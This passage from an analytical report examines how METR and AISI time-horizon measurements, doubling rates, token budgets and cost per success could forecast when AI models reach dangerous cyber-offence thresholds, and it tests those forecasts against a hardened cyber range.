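METR measured a wider gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and that there were too few tasks to measure very high success rates such as 95%. The table shows what the two curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, assuming for METR's curve that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

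| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1% | 27 hours | 830 hours |

The last row could matter to an attacker who can try a hundred times and needs one success. The curves agree at a 50% success rate, where METR has the most data, but at 1% they give either three days of work or five months.

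A low success rate on long tasks may also mean that the model can do a few of them and none of the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a related analysis of METR's data, in which the task length at which models had a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Repeated attempts therefore probably help an attacker less than the last row suggests.

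The trend over time depends less on the chosen reliability level. In METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. If that continues, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date when models reach a given horizon by a fixed amount, about 16 months if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. METR expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend but has not been able to measure them.

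### Doubling times for cyber attacks

AISI has calculated time horizons for cyber offence from a set of narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed experts on over a third of these tasks, and the experts estimated times for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months for 80% reliability. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

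At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. Four doublings would take that to just over four hours. The next table shows how long four doublings take at several published rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports two of these rates, both from the security research firm Lyptus Research.

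| Estimate | Doubling time | Four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 39 months |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 32 months |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 23 months |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 17 months |

AISI's revision took three months and shortened the projected wait by 13 months. The usual checks on a trend would not have revealed errors that large. When AISI left out any one model released before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so four doublings would take 16 to 20 months. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single past model, but this check cannot establish whether future models will follow it.

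The estimates also depend on how many tokens a model may use. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens to compare old and new models. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the best 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, which is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the February rate.

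The larger token budget lengthened newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which shortened the doubling time. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one, and four doublings would take about a year. The faster trend is probably the better guide to the hazard, since a well-funded attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens. It would have been harder to measure in earlier years because evaluators rarely gave older models such a large budget.

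### When the tasks run out

A model's time horizon can be longer than any task in the set used to measure it. AISI's longest narrow task takes a human 12 hours, and only six of its narrow tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too when AISI removed the limit. These results show that both models had long horizons but give little indication of how long.

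METR reached the same limit in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the pace METR has recently measured. When METR added an early measurement of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours.

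The Opus 4.6 result was also a surprise. In mid-January, when the best model was Opus 4.5 at about five hours, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Steady growth toward Cotra's median would have produced a 12-hour horizon about seven months after Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 came out after two and a half months. Cotra concluded in March that the forecast was much too conservative. The interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate is wide, so it is unclear how much of the jump was real, and there were too few long tasks to find out.

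Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. A time horizon measured on automatically graded tasks could therefore overstate how close models are to replacing researchers, which is one of Anthropic's thresholds.

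Human completion times add their own errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The stable doubling time is reassuring for anyone comparing models, but a forecaster who wants a date also needs the horizon to be on the same scale as the hazardous task. If METR's contractors are slow compared with the experts who estimate how long an attack takes, the two errors don't cancel, and a factor of 2.3 moves the forecast date by about five months at the recent pace of doubling.

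A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Other things being equal, a forecaster who extrapolated the pace from the easier range would have predicted later doublings too early. But later doublings came faster, so the underlying ability may have accelerated more than the horizons suggest.

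### What a success costs

Once a model succeeds on every run, its pass rate can't improve, but its cost per success can still fall. This cost is the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c/p*. A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $50 a run costs $2,500 per success, while one that succeeds 40% of the time at $170 a run costs $425. The second model is more useful to an attacker, even though each run costs more.

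Both Astra models had perfect pass rates on Zero Energy, but the median cost fell from $429 to $168. The lower cost affects how many people could afford the attack, which matters for a threshold that depends on widespread misuse rather than a single demonstration. The cost difference can't show when the first success became possible.

Before the first success, evaluators can only put a lower limit on the cost of a success. Ten failed runs at $168 each would show, with 95% confidence, that a success costs at least about $650, and the true cost could be infinite. Across AISI's own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose with the time a human needs, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling that time multiplied the minimum by between 1.6 and 2. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator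 could use the relationship between human time and minimum tokens to judge whether a failed run had too small a budget, which would remove one cause of false reassurance, but it can't show that a larger budget would have been enough.

Costs also change for reasons unrelated to ability, such as when a developer cuts its prices or a better prompt saves tokens. Token cost excludes the attacker's risk of being caught and, in biology, the weeks of laboratory work. It is most directly relevant to Anthropic's research threshold, which requires models to do the work of its staff at a competitive price. Even there, someone must first establish that the model can do the work.

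### Four tests of a useful signal

A quantity can be used to forecast when a threshold will be crossed only if it changes continuously before the first success, is measured on enough items, stays reasonably stable when elicitation improves, and has a known relation to the threshold. The table shows which of these conditions each candidate meets.

| Quantity | Continuous before success | Enough items | Stable under elicitation | Known relation to threshold |
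|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone estimate | Yes, unless one milestone always fails | No, usually one task | Not established | Only for the chosen route |
| Expert-help estimate | Yes | No | Not established | No, poor match even to true success rates |
| Rate from very many samples | Yes, if the model ever succeeds | Yes for short questions, no for long attacks | No, describes one set-up | Only for the item tested |
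| Fine-tuned smaller models | Yes, where examples exist | Yes for benchmarks, rarely for hazards | Partly, since fine-tuning is elicitation | Only for the ability tested |
| Time horizon | Yes | Yes for short tasks, few long ones | No, token limits change level and trend | Weak |
| Cost per success | No | No for the hardest attacks | No | Only where cost is part of the threshold |

Time horizons have the best overall record, because they cover many tasks and can rise for years before a model completes a particular attack. Extreme-value forecasts of rare behaviour are more precise about repeated attempts, but they describe a model that already exists. Time horizons are weakest in the last column. "The Last Ones" can be used to check how weak they are there, because AISI estimates that the attack takes a human expert 20 hours.

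Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 had used Opus 4.6 to predict when the best model's 50% horizon would reach 20 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours on software tasks. Lyptus measured it at about three hours on cyber tasks, with a limit of two million tokens. AISI saw a sevenfold gain from a larger budget, and multiplying Lyptus's figure by seven gives 21 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 20 hours |
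|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, software tasks | 4.2 months | May 2026 |
| 3 hours, cyber tasks | 5.7 months | May 2027 |
| 21 hours, cyber tasks adjusted for budget | Not needed | Already, in February 2026 |

Mythos Preview first finished the range in April 2026, and its two checkpoints together succeeded in nearly half their runs. The date forecast from the software horizon was therefore almost exactly right. The forecast from the cyber horizon, which measures the more relevant skill, was a year too late without the budget adjustment and slightly too early with it.

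The accurate forecast was probably lucky. On METR's curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete a 20-hour task nearly 40% of the time, but Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs on the range, which has a less than 1% chance of happening if the runs are independent. The horizon overstated what Opus 4.6 could do on the range, and faster progress than expected then offset the error.

AISI has data on both time horizons and ranges, but does not use the horizons to predict when models will solve the ranges. It says that its evidence can't show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold", or how the measured abilities would carry over to defended systems. Researchers could narrow that gap by measuring how long experts take on several hardened ranges and checking at which horizon models begin to solve each one. A forecaster who has only one range can choose among three starting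 points after the result is known. Data from ten ranges would show whether any of those starting points regularly gives the right date, but only after models had solved most of the ranges.
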